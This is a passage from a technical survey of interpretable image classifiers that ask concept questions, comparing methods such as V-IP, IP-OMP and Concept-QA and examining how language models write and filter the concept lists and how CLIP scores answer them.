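Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared V-IP with the generative version and with two methods based on *reinforcement learning*, in which a network learns from a numerical reward which questions to choose. In RAM, the reward comes only after the last question and depends on how well the classifier predicts the label. In RAM+, the network receives a reward after every question and maximises the sum. They also compared V-IP with a baseline that asks questions in random order and predicts the label with V-IP's classifier network.

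The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of questions, scaled by the size of the question set. A higher value means more accuracy from fewer questions.

| Task | Random order | RAM | RAM+ | Generative version | V-IP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.557 | 0.662 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.716 |
| Headlines | 0.423 | 0.389 | 0.431 | 0.691 | 0.680 |
| MNIST | 0.868 | 0.916 | 0.920 | 0.964 | 0.956 |
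| KMNIST | 0.775 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.872 | 0.911 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.735 | 0.770 | 0.804 | 0.831 | 0.849 |

(The appendix gives 0.664 for V-IP on headlines, which doesn't change the ranking.)

V-IP beat reinforcement learning on all five tasks and the generative version on two. On birds it did worse than the 2022 classifier, averaging 18.8 questions with 75.2% accuracy, compared with 14.7 questions and 76.7%. But it was much faster, choosing one question for a digit in 0.11 seconds instead of about 47, which cuts the time for the test set from four weeks to about two hours. The generative version was so slow that its figures come from a single run, whereas those for the other methods are averages over five.

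Chattopadhyay and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning does worse because its rewards come too rarely, whereas V-IP gets feedback on each question it adds. That can't be the whole explanation, since RAM+ also gets a reward after every question. Results on the headlines point to a different cause, because asking questions in random order did better there than RAM and almost as well as RAM+. The paper suggests that the reinforcement-learning methods end up with a worse classifier because they train it alongside a policy choosing among 1,000 questions. If so, part of V-IP's lead comes from a better-trained classifier rather than better questions.

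The generative approach keeps a slight advantage when training data are scarce. On two collections of real patients with about 500 training cases each, BSODA, which is based on a generative model, named the right disease in 72.6% and 81.1% of cases, against 70.6% and 80.6% for V-IP. V-IP did better on three sets of synthetic patients with 200 to 400 possible diseases. After asking 20 questions about symptoms, it was right in 68.1%, 59.9% and 51.3% of cases, against 55.6%, 47.5% and 44.6% for BSODA. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that two flexible networks need more examples than a model with the right assumptions built in.

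V-IP was also tested on colour photographs from CIFAR-10, with each question uncovering a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. It reached 93.6% accuracy after 9.8 patches on average, against 95.5% for an ordinary network given the whole image. However, those patches can cover up to 61% of the image, and they are not named concepts. The test shows that the training method works on photographs but gives little evidence about explanations in words.

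Another group, Covert and colleagues (2023), developed much the same method at the same time for *feature selection*, the problem of deciding which measurements of an input to obtain. In their 2024 paper on language models, Chattopadhyay and colleagues credit both groups with the variational approach.

Because V-IP drops the generative model, it provides no estimate of how much information a question was expected to give, or how close the second-best question came. A user can see which question the querier picked and how the posterior changed, but not why it picked that question over the others. Kolek and colleagues point out that the querier must also be retrained whenever the question set changes.

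### Matching pursuit on CLIP embeddings

A different method does without a trained querier. It comes from Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal, in *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI*, also published in 2023. The starting point is *sparse coding*, a technique from signal processing that approximates a vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a fixed collection. The collection is the *dictionary*, and its members are *atoms*. Here the vector $x$ is the CLIP embedding of an image, and each atom $d_j$ is the CLIP embedding of a concept's name, such as "black and white striped fur":

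$$x \approx \sum_j \beta_j d_j, \qquad \text{with only a few non-zero weights } \beta_j.$$

Finding the best such sum is NP-hard, so *orthogonal matching pursuit* (OMP) builds it greedily:

1. Set the *residual*, the part of the image embedding still unexplained, to the whole embedding.
2. Add the atom with the largest dot product with the residual, ignoring the sign.
3. Recompute the weights of all the chosen atoms so that their sum comes as close as possible to the image embedding. The difference is the new residual.
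4. Repeat until the residual is small or the explanation has the desired length.

The third step prevents repetition. After the method selects "black and white striped fur", the concept "stripes" may still closely resemble the image, but it has little in common with what remains unexplained, so the method selects a different concept next.

A linear classifier then predicts the class from the weights. The explanation consists of the chosen concepts, their weights $\beta_j$, and the importance that the linear classifier gives each concept for the predicted class.

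This takes less time to set up than V-IP, because only the linear classifier needs training. Extracting 10 concepts for each of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images took about 6 hours on one GPU, and extracting 50 took about 40 hours. V-IP took about four days to train on the same dataset.

### How matching pursuit relates to information gain

OMP and information pursuit both repeatedly pick the most useful item given what they already have. But OMP works on a single fixed vector, whereas information pursuit uses information gain, which is defined for random quantities.

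The two methods can't be connected simply by treating the image embedding as random and defining the answer to each question as the embedding's dot product with one atom. The first question would then depend only on the distribution of images and would be the same for all of them, whereas the first atom in OMP depends on the image.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead keep the image embedding $x$ fixed and draw a random vector $Z$ from a standard normal distribution, so that every direction is equally likely. The target to predict is the dot product $\langle x, Z\rangle$, and the answer to the question for atom $d_j$ is $\langle d_j, Z\rangle$. This answer predicts the target well if $d_j$ and $x$ point in nearly the same direction, and gives no information about it if they are at right angles.

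Both numbers are normally distributed, and their correlation $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of $d_j$ and $x$, so their mutual information is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$. A cosine of 0.2 gives 0.029 bits, and a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.068 bits. The atom with the largest absolute cosine is therefore the most informative.

For later steps, let $\Pi$ be the operation that removes from a vector everything the chosen atoms can already express. Information pursuit then selects

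$$\arg\max_j \frac{|\langle \Pi d_j, \Pi x\rangle|}{\|\Pi d_j\|\,\|\Pi x\|}.$$

Here $\Pi x$ is the residual, which is the same for every atom. OMP maximises only the numerator, so the two methods effectively differ only in the division by $\|\Pi d_j\|$, the length of the atom's unexplained part. OMP tends to avoid atoms that mostly repeat earlier ones, because their unexplained parts are short. IP-OMP, the version derived from information pursuit, compares only the directions of the unexplained parts. It always adds the atom that shrinks the residual most. Signal-processing researchers had already found this rule several times and often call it orthogonal least squares.

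The stopping rules also match, because the remaining uncertainty about the target is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\|\Pi x\|^2)$, which falls below a threshold exactly when the residual is short enough. *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (2025) presents the theorem as valuable mainly because it replaces mutual information with a linear projection, which takes far less computation.

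In simulations with 1,000 runs per setting, OMP and IP-OMP recovered the right atoms almost equally often. But the dictionaries were random vectors, which seldom resemble one another. Concept names such as "curved beak" and "hooked beak" are likely to have similar embeddings. Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention reports that the version with the division does better when atoms are strongly correlated, so the choice of algorithm may matter more for concepts than it did in the simulations.

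The theorem shows that IP-OMP is an exact case of information pursuit, but for an artificial target. IP-OMP maximises information about the image embedding and chooses concepts without using the class. Its few concepts can therefore describe the background or anything else that affects the embedding. In one example, nine concepts for a tiger include "black and white striped fur", "prey animal" and "A Savannah" with positive weights, although the photograph doesn't show a savannah, and "salty flavor" and "witch" with negative ones. For an aircraft carrier, "originated in Sussex, England" gets a large weight but has almost no effect on the linear classifier's output.

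The sign of a weight doesn't guarantee that a concept is present in or absent from the image, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues read a positive weight as a sign that the concept is relevant and a negative one as a sign that it is absent. Suppose the image embedding is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the first atom is $(1, 0)$. A second atom, $(0.96, -0.28)$, has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the image, which would be very high for CLIP. Fitting both atoms gives the second a weight of about −2.1, because it now corrects for what the first leaves over. Reading that negative weight as evidence that the concept is absent would be wrong. The weights describe how the concepts combine, and they can change whenever another concept is added.

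IP-OMP also differs from a chain of questions in that it uses the full image embedding to choose each concept, so the choice itself carries information about the image. V-IP chooses its next question from the earlier answers alone, so those answers contain all the information it has about the image. The extra information helps IP-OMP's accuracy. With CLIP scores as V-IP's answers, the first few concepts from IP-OMP predicted the class better than V-IP's first few questions on all five datasets. Over the whole curve, IP-OMP had the better trade-off on three datasets, the two methods were close on CIFAR-100, and IP-OMP did worse on CUB-200. But the user no longer gets a sequence in which each question follows from the previous answers. For the tiger, IP-OMP chose "witch" because it reduced the residual, and the earlier answers don't explain that choice.

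### Searching a tree of categories

OMP can also produce contradictory explanations, such as describing a cat with both "animal" and "vehicle", because it treats its atoms as unrelated. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) prevents this by arranging the concepts in a tree that runs from general categories to the classes, such as from animal to mammal to cat.

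Their atoms are the steps between categories. Each one is the embedding of a category minus the embedding of its parent, so the step from "bear" to "polar bear" should stand for whatever distinguishes polar bears, such as white fur. The steps along a path add up to the class at its end:

$$a_{\text{cat}} = a_{\text{animal}} + (a_{\text{mammal}} - a_{\text{animal}}) + (a_{\text{cat}} - a_{\text{mammal}}).$$

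Using differences avoids a trivial result. If "cat" were itself an atom, the shortest explanation for a photograph of a cat would be "cat".

The search starts at the root and can only add a child of the last category it reached, so it can't combine "animal" with "vehicle". A mistake near the top would make every later choice wrong too, so the method uses *beam search*, which keeps several partial paths at once and drops those with the largest residuals. Widening the beam from 1 path to 32 on ImageNet made the recovered categories more accurate with little extra running time.

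The method relies on the geometry of the embeddings. A category's descendants should lie close to it and apart from its siblings' descendants, and each step from parent to child should be perpendicular to the parent, so that making a category more specific doesn't change its general meaning. For CLIP embeddings of ImageNet photographs, Nguyen and colleagues found that most branches are compact and well separated and that the steps are nearly perpendicular to the parents. They also argue that the restricted search is less likely than OMP to add a wrong atom while it is still on the right path. They formally prove only that, in some cases, a known condition for finding the right atoms holds for the restricted search but fails for the full dictionary.

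They tested the method on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. It recovered the right categories more accurately than OMP and a concept bottleneck model, and its classification accuracy was comparable to theirs on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette. On ImageNet, with only a few training images per class, it also classified images more accurately than the other interpretable methods.

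These results are weaker evidence about explanations than they seem. The categories counted as correct for an image are the ones on the path to its class label, so a path that ends at the correct class automatically gets a full score. Nobody checked whether people could see the concepts in the photographs. Nguyen and colleagues also build the atoms in these experiments from images rather than text, by averaging the CLIP embeddings of each class's images and then averaging upwards through the tree. The step from bear to polar bear is therefore the average difference between two groups of photographs, which could reflect snow in the background as easily as white fur.

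The method needs a tree of classes. ImageNet has a curated one, but a language model had to construct one for CIFAR-100, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that a poor tree can lead to wrong explanations. The method also assumes that every image belongs to one of the classes at the ends of the branches. It cannot combine concepts freely either, so a striped cat and a plain one follow the same path unless the tree separates them.

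*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) brings the class back into the selection. It applies a greedy search inspired by OMP to the output of an ordinary trained classifier across the whole training set, instead of to one image's embedding. Each round adds the concept that best explains the part of that output that the concepts already chosen fail to predict. The candidates come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks embeddings down into many patterns, only a few of them active at a time. The patterns are named only after the selection. At test time, the classifier uses the concepts in the order they were selected and stops once it is confident, so easy images need fewer. The order is the same for every image, so an answer about a bird's beak could end the list early but could not change which concept comes next.

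## Where the list of questions comes from

All of these methods choose from a list that already exists. The early classifiers for birds used the 312 attributes that came with the dataset. ImageNet has no such list, and writing one by hand for 1,000 classes would take a long time. Since 2023, researchers have usually asked a language model to write the list.

### Prompts and filters

The standard recipe comes from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). It uses three separate GPT-3 requests for each class: one for the features that matter most for recognising it, one for things people often see around it, and one for its superclasses (the broader categories it belongs to).

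Each request includes two worked examples, the same for every dataset, to show GPT-3 the format. For "scuba diver", the features include "a wet suit", "flippers" and "a diving tank". Oikarinen and colleagues ran each request twice and pooled the replies for all classes. For birds, they used only the first request.

They also tried ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations between words, as the source of concepts. On four datasets this lowered the accuracy of their concept bottleneck model by at most 1.5 percentage points. On the bird dataset, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 2.2%, because ConceptNet could not supply concepts for names like "Groove billed Ani".

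The raw list is noisy, so five filters shorten it. They delete a concept if

1. it is longer than 30 characters;
2. its text embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.85 with the name of a class;
3. its similarity with another concept on the list is above 0.9;
4. its average CLIP score is low even on the five training images that match it best (the cut-off is between 0.25 and 0.28, depending on the dataset);
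5. a network unit trained to reproduce the concept's CLIP scores follows them too loosely on held-out images.

In their 2024 paper, Chattopadhyay and colleagues took over the finished lists and turned each concept into the question of whether it is present in the image. They give these sizes:

| Dataset | Classes | Questions | Questions per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 128 | 12.8 |
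| CUB-200 | 200 | 208 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 824 | 8.2 |
| Places365 | 365 | 2,207 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,523 | 4.5 |

The main text of the 2023 paper lists 211 concepts for birds, 2,202 for Places365 and 4,505 for ImageNet. The bird list is short partly because it comes from a single request. Bird species also share many features, so the duplicate filter probably merged many of their descriptions.

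### What the filters remove

Oikarinen and colleagues print every deletion from one run on CIFAR-10, which started with 177 concepts and ended with 142. Many of the deletions are sensible, such as "a cat", which only restates the class name, and "4 wheels", which repeats "four wheels". When they trained a model without any filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car".

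Other deletions are harder to defend. The class-name filter removed "animal" and "vehicle" for being too close to "dog" and "automobile". CIFAR-10 has six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, so an accurate answer to "animal?" would provide 0.97 bits, close to the one-bit maximum for a yes/no question. Information pursuit would probably have selected it first. A phrase such as "a living thing" can take its place if the language model wrote one. The duplicate filter removed "a large boxy body" and "a large, muscular body" because both resemble "a large body", even though "boxy" and "muscular" distinguish a truck from a horse.

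The fourth filter is meant to remove concepts that don't occur in the training images. On CIFAR-10 it removed "legs" and "long legs", although four of the ten classes are cats, dogs, deer and horses. The fifth removed "a wheel". The fourth filter measures whether CLIP responds strongly to a phrase, and the fifth measures whether a network can copy that response. CLIP responds weakly to CIFAR's low-resolution images, so Oikarinen and colleagues had to lower the cut-off for them.

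The filters hardly affect accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the model reached 86.3% with all of them and 86.6% with none. On ImageNet, turning off any one filter other than the duplicate filter changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Without the duplicate filter, the list grew from 4,380 concepts to 6,515 and accuracy fell by a point, which Oikarinen and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of optimising over so many concepts. They say the filters are meant to make the model easier to interpret and reduce the computation needed for training.

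### Does information pursuit need filters?

Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions*, argue that a question-asking classifier doesn't need filtered concept lists, because the concepts a filter would delete have almost no information gain, so the classifier will never ask about them. They asked GPT-3 once per class for its "useful visual attributes (and their values)". For the Blue Jay, the reply includes "Size: Medium", which becomes the concept "medium size". The unfiltered lists contain up to 45,000 concepts.

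Their argument about class names uses the information gain of "Is it a Blue Jay?" when all $N$ species are equally likely:

$$I(q(X);Y) = \log_2 N - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)\log_2 (N-1).$$

This approaches zero as $N$ grows. It is 0.47 bits for ten classes and 0.045 bits for 200 species. But the formula applies only to the first question. Once the answers have narrowed the candidates to a Blue Jay and one other species, equally likely, the same question gains one bit, and no other question can gain more. An unfiltered list therefore allows a chain to end by asking for the label, and a trivial question harms the explanation most at that point.

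For duplicates, they point out that once the classifier knows whether a bird is tiny, asking whether it is small adds nothing if the two answers always agree. Asking both can help if the answers contain errors. Suppose "feathers?" and "plumage?" divide the classes into the same two halves, and the answering model gets each wrong 10% of the time, independently. The first answer provides 0.53 bits of information and the second adds 0.21. The real benefit is probably smaller, since a model that is wrong about feathers is likely to be wrong about plumage too. Unreliable answers can still lead the classifier to ask near-duplicates, which make the chain of questions longer without telling the user anything new.

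The third case is a concept that never occurs, such as a red car among bird photographs. The question's information gain is zero if the answering model returns "no" for every image. But if the model tends to return "yes" for red birds, the question becomes informative and the classifier may ask it. Information gain therefore removes questions with useless answers, but not every question that makes no sense for the images.

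### Choosing concepts as a set

The filters judge concepts singly or in pairs. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang and colleagues, 2023), usually known as LaBo, instead scores a whole set of candidates from GPT-3 and searches for the set with the highest score. The score rewards concepts that help to tell classes apart and sets whose members differ from one another. It is *submodular*, which means that adding a concept $c$ helps a small set $A$ at least as much as it helps a larger set $B$ that contains $A$:

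$$F(A \cup \{c\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(B \cup \{c\}) - F(B).$$

A near-duplicate therefore adds little to the score once the concept it resembles is in the set. If a submodular score never falls when a concept is added, picking the best concept one at a time is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of that size. Information gain about the class has no such guarantee, because it isn't submodular in general (the red and striped tiles are a counterexample).

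LaBo selects its questions once, before any test image arrives, which determines the available questions but not their order. In principle, this could be combined with a method that selects the order. LaBo and the filters differ little in accuracy. In a comparison printed by Kolek and colleagues, LaBo scores 87.5% on CIFAR-10 and 67.4% on CIFAR-100, and the label-free model scores 86.8% and 67.5%.

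### What is on the lists

Chattopadhyay and colleagues print twelve concepts from each list. A person could check many of the bird concepts in a photograph, including "red legs", "a thin, black bill" and "yellow tips on the wings". "Pale gray or white color" is less helpful, because a "yes" could mean either color.

The bird list also includes "fast, erratic flight patterns", which a still photograph can't show. The label-free model for Places365 includes the concept "good acoustics", which is among the most heavily weighted for one class, along with "an audience" and "a stage at one end". The flight and acoustics concepts both passed a filter meant to keep only concepts present in the images. CLIP learned from captions, and people write about acoustics in captions for photographs of concert halls. A photograph of a hall can therefore score highly for "good acoustics" without showing how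 the hall sounds, and the "yes" means roughly that the image looks like a concert hall.

Some concepts that nearly name a class also remain on the list. The ImageNet list includes "a poodle", although ImageNet has separate classes for toy, miniature and standard poodles. One of the strongest concepts for a photograph of a hamper is "a laundry basket". A broad category can be a good question, since the classifier must still distinguish the three poodle classes after a yes to "a poodle". But the more a question resembles the label, the more of the recognition happens inside the answering model, and the less the chain explains.

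Asking for things "commonly seen around" a class adds concepts that describe its surroundings. A barn is reasonable evidence for a horse, but a classifier that relies on barns may do worse on horses photographed elsewhere. A user who sees "a barn: yes" in a chain at least knows that the classifier relied on the background.

The lists have gaps as well. Oikarinen and colleagues report that their model makes some errors because no concept on the list distinguishes two classes. In one example, it labelled a barn spider a European garden spider. They add that some snakes differ in patterns that are hard to describe in words. Adding questions can't fix this if the differences have no common names. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend having an expert work with the language model.

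The lists also vary from run to run. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated the ImageNet list again, they got 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523, and accuracy barely changed (71.9% against 72.0%). However, the concepts used to explain individual decisions, and their weights, could be quite different.

More recent papers keep most of this recipe:

- *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies it to chest x-rays. GPT-4o proposes the concepts, and CXR-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on medical images, filters them. A concept has to reach a similarity of 0.2 with at least one training image.
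- *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) addresses coverage by generating one list for broad categories and another for the specific classes. If a dataset has no broad categories, GPT-4 first groups the classes into some. The request for superclasses is gone.
- *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses GPT-3.5 with the recipe's original filtering strategy, and tests stability by generating the CIFAR-100 list five times and measuring how far the results overlap in meaning.

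The models are newer, but the test of whether a concept is visible is still an image–text similarity score. Filtering by that kind of score kept "good acoustics" and removed "legs".

### Does the wording matter?

A test with random words showed that a classifier can be accurate even when the descriptions it uses aren't good.

The test concerned a simpler classifier from *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (Menon and Vondrick, 2023). It has no question chain and needs no training. GPT-3 writes a set of descriptions $D_c$ for each class $c$, and CLIP compares the image with phrases such as "waffle, which has a round shape". The class with the highest average similarity wins:

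$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \frac{1}{|D_c|} \sum_{d \in D_c} s(x, d),$$

where $s(x,d)$ is the CLIP score of image $x$ for phrase $d$. This was slightly more accurate than using the class name alone, and it seemed to explain the prediction, because each description has its own score.

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Waffling around for Performance* that many of the descriptions were unlikely to help. Some were not visual ("a sour and spicy smell"), some seldom apply together ("steamed" and "fried"), and the descriptions of Peking duck, the dish, included "webbed feet". They therefore replaced the descriptions with random words ("foot loud") and random characters ("jmhj, !J#m"). The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets.

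| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.3% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.6% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% |
| One random set of descriptions, the same for every class | 58.2% |
| GPT-3's descriptions with their words shuffled | 57.6% |
| The descriptions of a different class | 55.0% |
| A general category, such as "food" | 59.0% |

Random text did as well as the descriptions. With two other versions of CLIP, the descriptions did better by only 0.2 and 0.6 points. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from averaging over many variations of the phrase, which gives a steadier estimate of what the class name means. When they used only the best-matching description instead of the average, accuracy over eleven datasets fell slightly below that of the class name alone.

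The descriptions have some effect. Swapping them between classes lowered the average by 3.5 points, and the score for satellite images by almost 10. For birds, the score was 52.5% with or without the swap, so the descriptions of each species' appearance apparently didn't help CLIP. Descriptions also added about 0.7 points on top of random text and a general category.

These results don't carry over directly to question-asking classifiers. Every phrase in the test contains the class name, so CLIP can classify the image without using the rest of the phrase. The question "red legs?" contains no class name, and replacing it with random text would leave the user with no explanation. The test does show that a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that CLIP uses the meaning of a description.

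*Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) replies that descriptions help if they are chosen correctly. Its method uses CLIP's own embeddings to pick descriptions for each class, without further training. These descriptions improve classification even when the evaluation removes the benefit of averaging over class names. The two findings are compatible because Roth and colleagues tested what GPT-3 wrote, whereas this paper tested the part of such text that CLIP can use.

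*Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models* (Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick, 2024) includes a baseline closer to a question-asking classifier, in which CLIP classifies from GPT-3's descriptions alone, without the class names. On five groups of closely related species (lichens, fish, grasses and other plants), accuracy was between 16% and 28%, where guessing would give 17% to 20%. The test sets seem to have been tiny, since all the percentages are consistent with 50 or 60 images per group. The result still suggests that for rare species, a language model's description can be nearly useless to CLIP without the name.

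### Learning the questions from images

All the lists described so far are fixed before training starts. Kolek and colleagues (ICCV 2025) instead use the training images to determine the questions. Every phrase has a CLIP embedding, so they can represent a list of $K$ questions as $K$ points in the embedding space and move those points during training.

A point that moves freely soon stops corresponding to any phrase. Kolek and colleagues therefore collected about 300,000 phrases. Some came from language-model lists for the benchmark datasets, and most from a small language model that wrote up to 20 visual concepts for each of many image captions. Its instructions forbid "or" and allow at most five words per concept. Whenever the classifier uses a learned point $\theta_i$, it replaces it with the nearest phrase:

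$$q^{(\theta_i)} = \arg\min_{q \in U} \|\theta_i - q\|^2,$$

where $U$ is the set of embeddings of all 300,000 phrases. CLIP then answers the question for that phrase. Because the rounding has no useful gradient, training again relies on a straight-through method.

The questions and the V-IP networks can't simply be trained together. The querier picks questions by their position on the list, and if position 17 changes from "reins" to "zebra stripes", everything it has learned about position 17 is out of date. Kolek and colleagues therefore alternate, with four updates of the networks for every update of the questions. The table shows what this contributes, and what the rounding to phrases costs. (ImageNet-100 is a 100-class part of ImageNet, and Stanford Cars consists of photographs of car models.)

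| Dataset | Questions asked | Alternating training | Joint training | Alternating, without rounding to phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.1% | 87.0% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 75.2% | 75.7% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 50 | 84.0% | 83.9% | 84.9% |
| CUB-200 | 100 | 74.5% | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| Stanford Cars | 100 | 82.4% | 79.2% | 82.1% |

Alternating helps a lot on CIFAR-10, moderately on birds and cars, and not at all on the other two datasets. Requiring every question to be a real phrase lowers performance by up to 4.7 points.

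On all six datasets tested, the learned questions gave higher accuracy than a list of the same size from a language model. Lists that started as random phrases ended within 5 points of lists that started with the language model's suggestions, and neither was consistently better. The training images evidently supply most of the information that the language model's knowledge of the classes was meant to add.

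The phrases Kolek and colleagues print cast doubt on their claim that the gain in accuracy comes "at no expense of interpretability" because each question is still a phrase in ordinary language. During training, "reins" became "mustang" and then "zebra stripes shining", and "wide mouth" ended as "freight maul". "Wood or gas fueled" became "large antelopes" and then "horns blaring", which describes a sound. In an example run on a jellyfish, the classifier asks about "spaghetti-like strands" (yes), a "duck quaking" (no) and a "UFO" (yes, presumably because of the bell shape). It also asks about an "anemone" when sea anemone is one of the possible classes. The class-name filter might have removed that question, and the answer, "yes", was wrong.

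The training objective explains these choices. It rewards phrases whose CLIP answers separate the classes, whether or not a person would give the same answers. "UFO" is a good question by that standard. The collection of phrases is the only constraint on meaning, so the most direct improvement would be to remove phrases for things a photograph can't show.

### Lists that evolve

Chiquier and colleagues also search for descriptions using training images, but a language model proposes the changes. Their method, LLM-Mutate, is an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidates, makes altered copies and retains those that do better. Random changes to text rarely produce anything useful, so the language model makes them instead:

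1. Fill the pool with random descriptions for each class.
2. Draw several candidates, favouring those that classify the training images well.
3. For one class at a time, show Llama 2, a language model from Meta, the old descriptions in order from worst to best, and have it write a new set.
4. Score the new sets with CLIP, keep the best one and repeat.

The language model is never given class names, so it can't reproduce descriptions of the species from its training data. Before the search for finer differences, a training stage separates each class from unrelated ones to establish what the whole group has in common. For lichens, the final descriptions are mostly about structure and rarely mention colour.

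| Species group | GPT-3 descriptions only | Class name only | Evolved descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichens | 28.3% | 23.3% | 48.3% |
| Wrasses (fish) | 16.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Wild ryes (grasses) | 22.0% | 32.0% | 58.0% |
| Manzanitas (shrubs) | 18.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Bulrushes (herbs) | 24.0% | 26.0% | 42.0% |

Chiquier and colleagues stress that the other methods had the advantage of knowing the class names. But their own method benefited from labelled training images, which the two baselines in the table did not use. The evolved descriptions also beat a fairer baseline, which learned its text from the same images by gradient descent and reached between 20% and 40%.

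A language model writes the evolved descriptions, so they tend to be normal phrases, unlike the points that Kolek and colleagues move through the embedding space. But the search selects descriptions by how well CLIP's scores separate the classes, so it can keep a fluent description that separates them for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

### Finding concepts first and naming them later

It is also possible to start without any phrases. A typical sparse autoencoder (AnyBottle gets its candidates from one) rebuilds each image embedding from a few learned directions:

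$$h = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad x \approx D h.$$

Here $x$ is the embedding, the columns of $D$ are the directions, and the entries of $h$ measure how strongly each direction is present. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training penalises the total size of $h$, so most of its entries are zero. A direction that is active mainly for images with stripes can serve as a concept. Someone then has to name it, for example by finding the phrase whose text embedding is closest or by looking at the images that activate it most.

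Using directions from an autoencoder can help with coverage, because they come from the images and may include differences missing from a language model's list. It also avoids questions about things that leave no trace in the images. The weakness is that a direction can be given the wrong name. The name doesn't affect the direction's value, so a wrong one leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged but makes every explanation that uses it misleading. In the method of Kolek and colleagues, by contrast, the classifier uses the embedding of the phrase itself, so a different phrase could change its answers and its accuracy.

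## Answering the questions with vision-language models

A question on the list is useful only if something can answer it for a new photograph. For the original bird attributes, a network trained on human labels gave the answers. The GPT-3 lists include "a hitch for towing" and "a family of penguins", for which nobody has labelled images. The answers to such questions have to come from a model that has already learned to connect text with images.

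### CLIP scores as answers

The simplest option is to use the CLIP score itself as the answer, as Chan and colleagues did in 2023. For an image $x$ and a question $q$, they compute

$$a(x,q) = \frac{\cos(I(x), T(q)) - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $I(x)$ and $T(q)$ are the CLIP embeddings of the image and the concept, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over all training images and all questions. A positive answer means that the phrase matches the image better than the average pairing does. The V-IP networks accept any number as input, so the rest of the method stays the same.

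A year later, three of the same researchers argued that such answers make the explanation unreadable. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give an example run on an ImageNet photograph. The first question is whether the image contains an ingredients label, and the answer is −1.35. The next question is about dorsal fins, and the last is about shrimp. After eleven questions, most of the probability is on bison, bighorn and Arabian camel.

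A user can tell that −1.35 is a low score, but not which other photographs would score −1.35 rather than −1.1 or −1.6. The history therefore fails the test that a user should be able to say whether any given image fits the answers. Two photographs almost never have exactly the same score, so, taken literally, a single answer would fit only one image. In practice, the networks treat nearby scores alike, but the user doesn't know how close two scores have to be for this to happen.

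The question about shrimp can help tell hoofed animals apart if the answer is a score. It looks absurd as a yes/no question because the answer is no for every hoofed animal, so the information gain is zero if only hoofed animals remain. But suppose photographs of bison average −1.0 for "shrimp" and photographs of camels average −1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. A cutoff of −1.2 then separates the two animals correctly 84% of the time, which is a gain of about 0.37 bits if they were equally likely. The querier learns to use such differences even if they have nothing to do with shrimp.

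The same thing happens with the shark photograph described earlier when CLIP scores supply the answers. After eight questions, all the probability is on the great white shark and the tiger shark. After two more questions, about a mahout (an elephant driver) and a shaggy mane, the classifier is more than 80% confident that the image shows a great white.

In 2023, Chan and colleagues wrote that noisy answers do not have a large impact on interpretability, and gave an example of a user correcting one. The classifier had labelled an airplane as a ship after six questions, and the score for "a nest" was 0.19, although the photograph shows nothing like a nest. Changing this score to −1 produced the right label. The example shows that a user can find and repair a wrong answer, but the user has to choose a number, and looking at the photograph doesn't help them decide between −0.5 and −2.

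### Why a threshold does not solve the problem

Counting every positive score as a yes turns the scores into yes/no answers and makes the chain easy to read, but many of the answers are wrong.

One reason is that the cut-off is the average score. If the scores spread evenly around it, half of all image–question pairs get a yes. For ImageNet, that would mean a yes for more than 2,000 of the 4,523 concepts on a typical photograph, when only a small fraction of them can be visible. The rule also applies the same cut-off to every phrase, although the right cut-off for "feathers" may differ from the one for "a brightly lit interior".

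Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried rescaling each image's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, then applying a threshold of 0.5. The two rules matched human answers on 49% to 66% of the sampled pairs, depending on the dataset.

Human labels make a better cut-off possible. Chan and colleagues chose one for the 312 bird attributes by comparing CLIP scores with the recorded labels on a validation set, but this requires the human labels that CLIP was supposed to make unnecessary.

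### Concept-QA

Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead train a small network, Concept-QA, to give yes/no answers. Its training labels combine CLIP's knowledge of images with GPT's knowledge of classes. They produce a pseudo-label for each training image and concept in three steps:

1. Give GPT the name of the image's class and a list of concepts, and ask whether each is salient for recognising that class. The permitted replies are "yes", "no" and "depends".
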